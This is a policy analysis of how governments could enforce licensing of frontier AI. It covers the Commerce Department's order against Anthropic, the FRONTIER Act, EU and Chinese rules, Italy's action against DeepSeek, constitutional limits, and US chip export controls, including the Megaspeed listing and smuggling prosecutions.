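With a published licensing law, companies would also know what they have to do. Under an unpublished framework, a developer has to guess which capabilities will worry officials, and a competitor cannot tell whether officials are treating it fairly. The Center for American Progress worries that a president could hold up one company's model while approving a rival's in which his family had invested. The Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" in March, so the company had some reason to doubt that the government would be neutral.

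### Why the letter worked so quickly

The government got Anthropic to withdraw two of its most important products within about a day, without a court hearing, while Ofcom was still trying to collect its fines from 4chan months after imposing them.

All five steps of enforcement were easy against Anthropic. The company sold the models publicly under its own name, and its headquarters, managers and much of its money were in the United States. Commerce could issue the order itself. Wilful violations of the export-control statute can bring up to 20 years in prison, a much more serious threat to an executive in San Francisco than to one in Hangzhou. Anthropic also kept the models' weights on servers it controlled, so it could cut off every user at once, which would have been impossible with an open-weight model.

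The legal basis was much less secure than the speed suggests. Mayer Brown identifies two grounds in the letter: a power to place interim controls on new technologies essential to national security, and a power to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology.

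Anthropic's customers also received only answers to questions they sent over the internet, not copies of the models. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had said that this kind of remote access to software is not an export. Congress was considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the department already had that power. The worldwide scope is also hard to reconcile with a rule about military intelligence in particular countries, since it required a licence even for people with no connection to those countries or to military intelligence.

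Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the letter, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Such a challenge is difficult because the export-control statute exempts Commerce's decisions from most of the usual rules for judicial review of agencies. A company in Anthropic's position must also weigh a lawsuit that may take months against the revenue it can recover by negotiating.

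A legally doubtful order can therefore be effective against a domestic company because the company obeys it while the courts decide whether it is lawful. The East India Company's admiralty bonds had the same effect, although a court later held them unlawful. A foreign company that can safely wait for the ruling has much less reason to obey.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed bill for putting American oversight of frontier AI on a statutory basis is the US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it as H.R. 9925 on 23 July. It divides developers into three groups, each with all the duties of the groups before it:

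- A frontier developer has trained, or started training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. It must publish a report on each new frontier model by the time it deploys it, and normally report serious safety incidents to the government within 72 hours.
- A large frontier developer also had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. It must publish a safety framework, pay for an independent audit every year and register with the Commerce Department.
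- A very large frontier developer had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. It must also hire a verification organisation to assess it continuously and report at least every six months.

The auditor checks whether the company has followed its own safety framework, so a company could pass the audit even if its framework were too weak. The verification organisation judges whether the framework is good enough.

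The bill requires verification organisations, not developers, to hold a licence, which they can lose if models they have approved turn out to be unsafe. A large developer must register to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model, but it only has to file a statement and pay a fee, and Commerce has no power to refuse. Licensing the verifiers gives the government some of the benefits of licensing developers without making it approve every model, although the verifiers' income will come from the companies they judge.

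The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days after making a preliminary determination that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making new findings. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack.

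An order would also bind anyone who knowingly acts in concert with the developer. This could include a cloud company that kept running a suspended model, which would give Commerce another way to enforce the order if the developer refused to obey.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day for breaking the reporting and assessment rules, and up to $10 million for disobeying an emergency order. Wilful disobedience could also bring up to ten years in prison. But the specific penalty for failing to register is only $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year. That is about 1% of average annual spending for a company that has spent $1 billion in three years. Most of the deterrence would have to come from the larger penalties, and an unregistered developer would probably also be breaking the audit and publication rules.

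Some well-funded newcomers would escape most of these duties. A company has to meet both the revenue test and the spending test to count as large, so a laboratory that spent $5 billion on research without selling anything would not need to register or pay for an audit. Safe Superintelligence, an American start-up, had reportedly raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without releasing a product. Such a company would still be subject to emergency orders once it started a big enough training run, but Commerce might not know about the run.

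Employees might report violations, but the bill does little to protect them. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* objects that the sponsors dropped whistleblower protections from an earlier draft. The bill lets members of the public report incidents confidentially, but an employee who does so could still lose his job. The omission weakens detection, the first step of enforcement, because people inside a laboratory are the most likely to notice a secret training run.

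The bill would also make a repeat of the Anthropic episode harder. Federal officials could restrict a model for imminent catastrophic risk only through the new emergency procedure, and a developer could sue if they restricted it for that reason in any other way. However, Commerce justified the June letter partly by the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence, and a future administration could cite the same risk to argue that the limit did not apply.

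The House referred the bill to two committees on the day of its introduction, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no later action as of early September. In November, Democrats won majorities of at least 259–173 in the House and 56–44 in the Senate. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might advance it without Obernolte. Her version would add audits of AI systems that help build their successors. It would override only state laws weaker than the federal one, whereas the original would stop states from adding their own requirements on transparency, audits and incident reporting.

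The old bill will expire when the new Congress meets in January 2027, so its sponsors will have to introduce it again. Most bills need 60 votes to pass the Senate, and Trump, who has objected to measures that could slow the industry, can veto any bill that Congress passes. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes bipartisan interest in rules for frontier models but calls their scope and timing uncertain under divided government.

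Representative Ted Lieu, who joins the House Democratic leadership in January, has a rival proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But Broadband Breakfast reports that the bill covers only systems a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing, so it would probably not have applied to the Hugging Face breach.

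### Foreign developers under the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act defines a frontier developer as an entity "operating in interstate or foreign commerce". This should include a Chinese company that sells Americans access to a frontier model. It probably does not include one that trains a model in China and sells it only there, because the Supreme Court has held that a general reference to foreign commerce does not overcome the presumption against extraterritoriality.

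Even a foreign company with American customers could dispute whether it must register and undergo audits. The bill counts AI spending "in interstate or foreign commerce", and a company that pays Chinese engineers to work in Chinese data centres may argue that little of its spending qualifies. If that argument succeeded, an emergency order could still cover its American service. A company gives its American offices and a point of contact on the registration form, but the bill does not require a foreign developer to appoint a representative in the United States.

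### How European and Chinese rules reach foreign providers

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, explicitly applies to any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. It also applies to foreign AI systems if people use their output in the EU. A provider outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative there before it places a general-purpose model on the market, though some open-weight models are exempt. The representative gives regulators an address for legal papers but no access to the provider's money.

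The EU AI Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. The provider of such a model must notify the European Commission, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order them to restrict or withdraw a model.

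The provider doesn't need the Commission's approval before it sells the model, so this is not a licence. The Act also doesn't cover research and development done before a model reaches the market. A company in California or Shenzhen can therefore train any model without breaking EU law, as long as it keeps the model and its output out of Europe.

China comes closer to licensing. Its rules on generative AI have applied since August 2023 to services offered to the public in mainland China. A service that could influence public opinion, a category that includes most chatbots, must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before launch. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the main internet regulator, publishes lists of registered services and had registered 302 by the end of 2024. Developers that do not offer a service to the public in China are exempt.

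Chinese regulators can order websites and apps to close, and they pressure the companies that distribute them. Apple removed many ChatGPT-style apps from its Chinese app store shortly before the rules took effect, reportedly telling developers that they lacked the necessary permits. In June 2025 the regulator announced that it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products in the first stage of a campaign against AI misuse. The campaign's targets included unregistered services.

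If a service based abroad breaks China's rules, the regulator can ask other agencies to take technical measures against it, which in practice means blocking. China already had an extensive system for blocking foreign websites, so it could add AI services with little extra effort. A democracy that wanted to enforce its licences as thoroughly would have to build such a system first, and the Spanish football blocks suggest that it would also block lawful websites.

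### Italy's action against DeepSeek

Italy had an early chance to test European powers against a foreign AI provider. In January 2025 DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a chatbot that quickly became one of the most downloaded apps in the world. On 28 January Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the company what personal data it collected and where it stored them. The next day the app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian app stores.

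DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. The Garante called the response completely insufficient. On 30 January it ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data and opened an investigation.

Although the Garante acted under privacy law, which does not require a licence, its position was much like Ofcom's with 4chan. It had a reasonable legal claim over a service that Italians were using, but DeepSeek had no Italian office to search and no known Italian assets to seize. After the order, people who had already installed the app could keep using it, and many Italians could still reach the website.

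The Garante could do even less about the model. DeepSeek had published the weights of its R1 model under a licence that let anyone run, modify or sell it. American companies soon offered R1 on their own servers, and an Italian with suitable hardware could run a version at home without sending any data to China. This largely resolved the Garante's privacy concern, which was about where the data went. But a regulator that considered the model itself dangerous would have achieved almost nothing by acting against DeepSeek.

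OpenAI, by contrast, blocked Italian users when the Garante acted against ChatGPT in March 2023. It negotiated and restored the service about four weeks later, with clearer privacy information and a way to object to the use of personal data. OpenAI had a reason to settle because it wanted paying customers throughout Europe, whereas DeepSeek offered its chatbot for free and earned little or nothing from Italians.

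DeepSeek was later more cooperative with a different Italian regulator, the competition authority, which investigated whether the company had warned users clearly enough that its chatbot could invent facts. The authority closed the case around the start of 2026 after DeepSeek promised better warnings. A foreign provider with few assets in a country may still comply with orders that require little of it, such as adding a warning, but a regulator should not expect it to give up a model or stop a training run.

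### The objection that licensing is unenforceable

Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, argued that malicious developers would ignore a licensing requirement. Governments could monitor data centres for large training runs, but as training costs fell, more developers would be able to build models with any given capability. Monitoring all of them would require draconian surveillance and unprecedented international cooperation. In their view, licensing would delay the spread of these capabilities by a few years at most.

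Their example was Falcon, one of the most capable open models at the time. Its developers trained it on 384 chips for 60 days, for an estimated cost of less than $1 million. If the chips ran at 40% of their top speed, the hardware method gives about 2.5 × 10²³ operations, about 1/400 of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. A run at that threshold would need about 29,000 of the much faster chips in the earlier example for 100 days. Very few organisations can carry out a run that large, and they can't easily hide it.

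Kapoor and Narayanan accepted that a licence limited to the most powerful models might be more feasible, but argued that enforcing it would still require extraordinary powers unless every capable developer complied voluntarily. Commerce stopped Anthropic in June 2026 with a letter and no surveillance, which is partial evidence against their argument. But a developer outside American jurisdiction could have ignored the same letter, which supports their objection.

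The FRONTIER Act is vulnerable to their argument about costs because it lets Commerce raise the compute threshold but not lower it. If better methods allow a developer to produce a dangerous model with 10²⁵ operations, only Congress can extend the law to cover it. The sponsors wanted to avoid burdening small companies as computing gets cheaper, but a fixed threshold will miss more of the dangerous models as methods improve.

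A delay of a few years may still be worthwhile, because governments could use the time to repair vulnerable software or develop defences against biological weapons. But if foreign competitors don't slow down too, the licensing state may lose its lead and still face the danger.

### The objection that licensing concentrates power

Kapoor and Narayanan also argued that licensing would leave advanced AI to a handful of large companies. If thousands of apps relied on the same model, an attacker who found a flaw in it could exploit them all. If every employer used the same model to screen job applications, an applicant rejected by one might be rejected by all. The few licensed companies would also gain influence over political opinion and over the regulator. Kapoor and Narayanan preferred that a diverse group of companies, academics and charities build and test the most advanced models.

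The usual reply is that the cost of computing has already concentrated the industry. A company that can afford a $1 billion training programme can also afford an audit, so a licence limited to such companies should exclude very few others. The FRONTIER Act's revenue and spending tests follow this reasoning. Representative Scott Franklin, another sponsor, said the Act covers only the handful of companies with the most powerful models and leaves start-ups alone (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

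This is convincing about the cost of compliance, but less so about officials' discretion. If officials can refuse or delay a licence, an established company with good political connections has an advantage that no spending threshold removes, as the East India Company did under William III. A licensing law could reduce this advantage with published standards, deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal, all of which were missing from the American arrangements in the summer of 2026.

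The two objections are also in tension. A licence that anyone can evade will not concentrate the industry very much, because unlicensed developers will still compete. The worst kind of licence restrains law-abiding domestic companies but not foreign ones, and it is also the easiest kind for a state to create by accident.

### Constitutional limits in the United States

Congress has broad power to regulate commerce, which should cover companies that sell AI models. The First Amendment's protection of free speech is a more serious obstacle to licensing. American courts are especially suspicious of prior restraints, which require people to get official permission before they speak or publish.

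The most relevant cases concern encryption. In the 1990s the US government required an export licence to publish encryption source code on the internet. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, sued because he wanted to share his program with other researchers. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that the code was protected speech and that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court then withdrew its ruling so that it could reconsider the case, but the government relaxed the rules before the court could rule again. In 2000 another appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code.

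Model weights are less clearly speech than source code is. Programmers can read source code and use it to exchange ideas, but nobody can read the hundreds of billions of numbers in a model. But researchers publish weights so that others can check and extend their work, which is a normal part of scientific communication. Courts have also allowed some restrictions aimed at what a program does rather than what it expresses. In 2001, for example, an appeals court upheld an order against posting code that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The Supreme Court has not decided how these principles apply to weights.

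If publishing weights counts as speech, a licensing law would need strong procedural protections. In *Freedman v Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court held that a film censor must act quickly and bear the burden of proof, and that a prompt court decision must be available. The FRONTIER Act puts the burden of proof on the Secretary at an internal hearing. But a developer could not ask a court to review the reasons for a provisional order until the order expired or became final, which could take 45 days. This may be too long for a researcher who wants to publish.

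A licence to conduct research would be more controversial than a licence to sell a product, and the two are hard to separate when a training run is also an experiment. A law limiting the use of huge computing clusters, regardless of what their owners planned to publish, would probably be easier to defend than one that let officials approve research topics or papers.

In 1979 a federal judge temporarily stopped *The Progressive*, an American magazine, from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar information. Even a court order that the First Amendment allows can't keep information secret once it has been published, and the same would be true of an AI model's weights.

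The president also needs legal authority to act. In 1952 the Supreme Court held that Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress or the Constitution. If a court thought Commerce's June 2026 letter went beyond what the export laws allow, it could reject the letter without deciding whether an AI model is speech.

The First Amendment protects foreign developers less than domestic ones. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. In January 2025 it upheld a law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to American app stores and hosting companies, even though 170 million Americans used it. The government therefore has more legal freedom to act against foreign developers, which it often can't reach, than against domestic developers, which it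 can.

### Who is within reach

The table compares what a licensing state can do in each case. "Selling locally" means offering the model to customers in that state.

| Developer | Do the rules cover it? | What the state can do | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic leader | Yes | Order it to stop, fine it and prosecute its managers | It complies quickly, as Anthropic did |
| Domestic newcomer | Only above the thresholds | The same, once the state notices it | It complies if found, but may stay unnoticed until it releases a model |
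| Foreign firm selling locally | Usually | Fine it, block it and put pressure on app stores and payment firms | It complies if the market is valuable, and otherwise leaves |
| Foreign firm not selling locally | Usually not | Restrict its supplies, such as advanced chips, or ask its home state to act | It carries on unless it needs those supplies |
| Publisher of open weights | Often, with exemptions in the EU | Punish a publisher within reach and remove copies from local websites | The state can prevent publication at home, but cannot recall copies |
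| Foreign state | No | Negotiate, impose sanctions or restrict supplies | It stops only if it gains more by agreeing |

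## Chip and cloud licensing as a test of enforcement

A state that cannot enforce its licensing rules against a foreign AI developer may still have power over the companies that supply the developer's chips. The United States has required licences to send advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. In November 2026 it extended the requirement to data centres in other countries that rent computing power to Chinese companies. No state has yet tried to enforce a licence for AI development abroad, so these controls are the closest available test of how well such enforcement would work.

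### Why chips are easier to control than models

Very few companies can make a leading AI chip. Nvidia designs most of them, and its main competitors outside China, such as AMD and Google, are also American. Nearly all of these companies pay TSMC, of Taiwan, to manufacture their chips. TSMC buys the machines that print the finest circuits from a single Dutch company, ASML. Three companies make almost all of the high-speed memory the chips need. A government with influence over these businesses can affect almost the entire world supply of these chips.

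A developer that wants to stay at the frontier needs new chips every few years, because old ones fail and newer ones do the same work with less electricity. A supplier that refuses to sell can therefore hurt even a developer that already has a large cluster.

Control is harder once the chips leave the factory. A chip sells for around $30,000 and a server with eight of them fits in a crate, so a small shipment can be very valuable. The same chip can train a weapons model or recommend videos, so an exporter has to find out who the buyer is and what the buyer will do with it.

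### How American law covers chips made in Taiwan

A chip can travel from a Taiwanese factory to a Malaysian data centre without ever entering the United States. An ordinary export rule would not cover that sale. The foreign direct product rule does, because it treats some goods made abroad as subject to American export regulations. It has two tests:

1. The product must come directly from certain American technology or software, or from a factory whose essential equipment does.
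2. The product must be going to a destination, or for a use, that the rule covers.

Almost every advanced chip passes the first test, because chip factories everywhere depend on American design software and machines. The version for advanced computing chips makes the second test easy to pass too. In the *AI Diffusion Rule* from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, that version covers items "destined to any location worldwide". The law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that the November 2026 rule kept this worldwide scope.

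Regulating foreign-made chips because they were made with American machines is an ambitious use of jurisdiction to prescribe, which is a state's authority to make laws that apply to particular people or conduct. Where a factory's equipment comes from is not one of the usual grounds for that jurisdiction. The United States can argue that the chips threaten its security, but other governments need not accept this.

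Their agreement matters less than it would for a fine, because the United States can enforce the rule without sending officials to Taiwan. It can cut off a disobedient manufacturer's access to American machines, software and spare parts, and the manufacturer could not operate for long without them. When the United States extended a version of the rule to Huawei in 2020, TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders, although Huawei was one of its largest customers.

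A manufacturer that is willing to follow licensing rules can still be deceived. In 2024, TSMC stopped supplying a Chinese chip designer after researchers found silicon that TSMC had made for the designer inside a Huawei AI processor.

### The controls since October 2022

The United States has tightened and loosened its controls several times. The first set, of 7 October 2022, restricted China's access to advanced chips, supercomputers and chipmaking equipment, as BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) recounts. Nvidia then designed versions of its chips with slower connections for Chinese customers, and in October 2023 BIS restricted those too. It also began to require licences for chips sent to other countries for companies headquartered in China. In December 2024 BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*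 (2024) widened the rules on foreign-made goods. The following month, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* introduced worldwide chip licensing and a control on the weights of the most advanced closed models. The Trump administration told its officers in May 2025 not to enforce that framework, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. In January 2026 BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that officials would refuse licences to sell China chips in the class of Nvidia's H200, and had them consider each application on its merits. Later in 2026 BIS moved back towards restriction. It first issued guidance that licences are still necessary for Chinese companies' units anywhere in the world, as Crowell's *BIS Confirms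 Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. It then issued the November rule.

### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the best AI chips could apparently still rent time on them lawfully in nearby countries. As the controls tightened, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) attributes much of this to data centres that served customers in China.

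The official text, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, which means that it applies immediately while BIS collects comments, in this case until 19 January 2027. Its main provisions are:

- **Data centres.** Anyone who knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre that gives certain companies access to more than 12 million units of computing performance needs a licence to send them. The companies are those with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or in one of more than 20 countries under an American arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The data centre can be anywhere.
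- **Five more countries.** Sending advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil requires a licence whatever their use. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments.
- **Existing services.** Data centres that already provide this much computing power to the listed companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".
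- **Chip factories.** Manufacturers have fewer ways to show that an advanced chip designed by an unapproved company falls outside the controls.
- **Model weights.** The rule formally cancels the January 2025 framework, including its general control on weights.

Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the United Arab Emirates among the places where a licence is now required, except for transactions among pre-approved companies. It notes that Israeli chip designers cannot qualify for one of the two kinds of approved status, so the rule may disrupt companies with no connection to China.

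The 12 million units can be in one data centre or spread across several "linked" ones that share their work, so a company cannot avoid the rule by splitting a connected cluster between two buildings. The rule exempts systems that only rank or recommend products and content, such as the one behind a video site's suggestions, provided somebody reports the arrangement to BIS.

The rule still applies after delivery. If a Malaysian data centre buys chips for local customers and later rents them to a Chinese company above the threshold, BIS counts the change of use as a new transfer that needs a licence. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), exporters must warn their buyers about this.

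A licensing rule that depends on what a seller knows gives the seller a reason not to ask questions. BIS has tried to remove that reason by requiring exporters to obtain information about the data centre's checks on its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide this information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a prohibited use. Holland & Knight explain that exporters must also consider whether a customer that appears permissible is training a model on behalf of a Chinese company.

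Relying on sellers to question their customers makes private companies responsible for detection. Nvidia can refuse to ship to a customer who will not answer, which is much faster than a government investigation. But Nvidia earns money from each sale, and a careful customer may satisfy it with a false answer.

BIS also enforces the 90-day deadline by threatening to stop a data centre's owner from getting more chips, since it cannot easily remove the ones already in a building in Johor. A data centre that plans to expand has more to lose from this than one that intends to run its present chips until they fail.

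Since the general control on weights ended, a laboratory no longer faces a standing licence requirement when it moves the weights of an advanced closed model to a server abroad. To control such a transfer, BIS would have to rely on other powers, such as a company-specific letter like the one it sent Anthropic in June. Nobody had enforced the old control, so its removal changes little in practice, but it shows that the administration prefers to license hardware.

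### What 12 million units can train

BIS measures chips by total processing performance (TPP), the number of operations a chip can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. A total of 12 million TPP is therefore equivalent to about 760 H100s. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites a rounder estimate of 750 H100s or H200s.

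The hardware method can convert this into training compute. If each of the 750 chips performs 10¹⁵ operations a second at full speed, and the software uses 40% of that speed:

750 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second

Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the cluster performs about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in that time. The table compares this total with larger ones.

| Training compute (operations) | What it corresponds to | Time on 750 H100s |
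|---|---|---|
| 2.3 × 10²⁴ | A 90-day run at the threshold | 90 days |
| 3.3 × 10²⁴ | DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024 | About 127 days |
| 10²⁵ | The EU's presumption of systemic risk | About 386 days |
| 10²⁶ | The threshold in the FRONTIER Act | More than 10 years |

The DeepSeek figure comes from applying the rule of thumb for language models to the 37 billion parameters V3 uses for each token and its 14.8 trillion training tokens.

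These times assume that one customer has all the chips day and night, that none of them fail, and that training uses 16-bit arithmetic. An H100 can perform twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers, but its TPP stays the same because the numbers are half as long. A developer that could train entirely in 8 bits at the same 40% would reach 10²⁵ operations in about 193 days.

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) calls the threshold notably low. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), a company could have received 26.9 million units of total processing performance (TPP) a year without a licence under the January 2025 framework. That is equivalent to about 1,700 H100 chips.

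750 chips is a small number for a business that rents out computers. But a Chinese developer could use slightly fewer to train a model on the scale of DeepSeek's V3 in a little over four months without triggering the data-centre rule. V3 was among the best open-weight models when it came out, though it is now well behind the frontier. The threshold does rule out a frontier training run in any reasonable time, because a run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days needs nearly forty times the permitted number of chips.

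The margin is useful because the limit applies to each data centre or linked group separately. A developer could rent permitted amounts in several unconnected data centres, but training one model requires the chips to exchange data constantly. Data centres connected well enough for that would probably count as linked.

### Whether BIS can license a service

Commerce's letter to Anthropic and the November rule both raise the question of whether remote access counts as an export. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was outside its export regulations, and WilmerHale describe the new rule as a significant exception to that advice. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would give it power over remote access. The House passed the bill in January 2026 (Wise, 2026, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*), but it has not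 become law.

The rule's defenders can answer that it regulates chips, which Congress has clearly allowed BIS to do. The licence is for sending or transferring the hardware, and the remote customer is just the reason for requiring it. This argument works well for a new shipment but is less convincing for chips that have been in a Thai data centre for two years, when only the customer logging in has changed.

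BIS also claims that some of the rentals were illegal all along. Its October 2023 rule covered chips exported "for an entity" with headquarters in China. BIS now argues that this always included a Chinese company that was the purchaser or remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It has told companies that violated the rule to report themselves. A National Law Review article mocked this reasoning, and Morrison Foerster calls the claims about past deployments contestable.

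The dispute matters for deterrence. Companies that relied on the earlier advice may now fear penalties for conduct they thought was lawful, so they have a reason to avoid Chinese customers altogether and to keep quiet about past dealings. A regulator that depends on information from cloud companies may lose some of it if honest answers lead to prosecution.

BIS (2026) announced the rule with the unusual statement that it was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale sees this as a sign that agencies disagreed about the rule. Cloud companies may wonder how strictly BIS will enforce a rule it didn't write.

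### Megaspeed

Megaspeed is a cloud company in Singapore that bought Nvidia chips. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports that its deals with Nvidia were worth $12 billion. American authorities have been investigating whether it diverted chips to China, which Megaspeed denies. Free Press Journal's *US Blacklists Megaspeed, Six Affiliates As Jensen Huang Returns As Nvidia CEO* gives most of the timeline:

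- In 2024 the Commerce Department opened an inquiry after noticing suspicious activity.
- In May 2025 investigators asked Nvidia for records of its direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed.
- In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on its internal "no-sell" list.
- On 12 November 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after news of his relationship with a former Megaspeed executive.
- On 17 November the Commerce and Justice Departments announced that they were investigating Megaspeed for possible crimes.
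- On 23 November Commerce added Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to its Entity List. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang the same day.

The Entity List names foreign companies that need a licence to receive goods subject to American export regulations. Commerce has added Megaspeed and six other companies to the list, and officials will refuse licences for them by default. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) emphasises that Commerce based the listing on a "significant risk" of diversion and did not claim that any diversion had occurred.

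This low standard of proof is meant to make the list fast. A committee of officials can list a company because of a risk, without having to prove a crime beyond reasonable doubt as a prosecutor must. Yet the government took about two years to list Megaspeed, and Nvidia had stopped selling to it 17 months before the listing. Commerce's request for records probably prompted Nvidia to stop.

The delay in listing Megaspeed may have had causes other than a lack of evidence. According to The Korea Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed cloud company linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), Commerce had not added any company to the blacklist since October 2025, around the time the United States and China agreed a truce in their trade war. It had also held off listing the AI company DeepSeek and the memory manufacturer CXMT. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, complained publicly that Megaspeed was still not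 on the list. Democratic lawmakers are investigating whether Nvidia influenced Commerce's handling of the case.

American officials suspect the former Megaspeed executive, Alice Huang (no relation to Jensen Huang), of working for Chinese intelligence. China calls the accusation groundless, and NPR could not verify it. Megaspeed says she left in August 2025. The listing came within two weeks of a scandal, although officials had long had much the same legal power and had not used it. In the deterrence formula, political reluctance lowers the probability of punishment as much as a lack of investigators does.

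Chris McGuire, a former export-control official at the National Security Council, argues that the listing will not affect Megaspeed's purchases of AI chips. HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026) reports his objection that Commerce did not expressly apply the foreign direct product rule to the company, so chips made outside the United States could still reach it unless other rules cover them.

Other rules probably cover the most advanced foreign-made chips. The November rule separately requires a licence to send these chips to Singapore, Malaysia or Thailand, and Megaspeed has no American parent to exempt it. McGuire's objection is stronger for less advanced chips and for shipments to other countries. Still, it is odd that the government left doubt about whether its measure against Megaspeed covers foreign-made chips, since renting them out is the company's main business.

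### Smuggling cases

Smugglers generally hide the real buyer behind a company in a third country or describe the goods as something less sensitive. American prosecutors have brought cases against at least 17 defendants in six investigations.

In October 2025 the owner of Hao Global, a Texas company, pleaded guilty to charges over smuggling H100 and H200 chips. Prosecutors said those involved had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth. The plea is strong evidence that chips were moving unlawfully.

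The case involving Super Micro, an American server manufacturer, concerns far more money, but so far it rests only on accusations. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people connected with the company, including one of its founders, with conspiring to divert servers containing Nvidia chips to China. They alleged that a company in Southeast Asia had bought about $2.5 billion of servers as part of the scheme. They did not charge Super Micro itself.

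If the Super Micro allegations are true, the servers in that case were worth about 13 times BIS's 2025 budget of about $191 million. Congress has since increased that budget, but BIS also has to license and police exports of everything from aircraft parts to chemicals. For years it had a single export-control officer to cover Southeast Asia. Officers abroad cannot search a warehouse without the local government's permission, so more staff would help only where the host country cooperates.

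These prosecutions reached people in the United States or companies that did business there. A buyer in Shenzhen faces little risk of arrest. He may lose his deposit if customs officers stop the shipment, but if he pays a middleman only on delivery, the middleman bears most of the loss.

### Smuggled chips and licensed chips

Nobody knows how many chips reach China unlawfully. The Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into the country in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because little of the smuggling can be observed. Prosecutors' cases give only a minimum, while advertisements and dealers' claims may count the same chips several times.

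Chinese companies reportedly received approvals covering nearly 900,000 chips between December 2025 and May 2026, more than six times the median estimate of the number smuggled in a whole year. Companies may not have bought all the chips they were approved for, and China has at times discouraged them from buying, so the number delivered may be much lower. The two figures also cover chips of different quality.

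Even so, the comparison suggests that the government's own licensing decisions can affect China's supply more than smugglers do. If better enforcement had stopped half of the 140,000 smuggled chips, it would have kept 70,000 chips out of China, less than a tenth of the number reportedly approved. A licensing authority that wants to slow a competitor has to refuse licences as well as catch people who evade the licensing rules.

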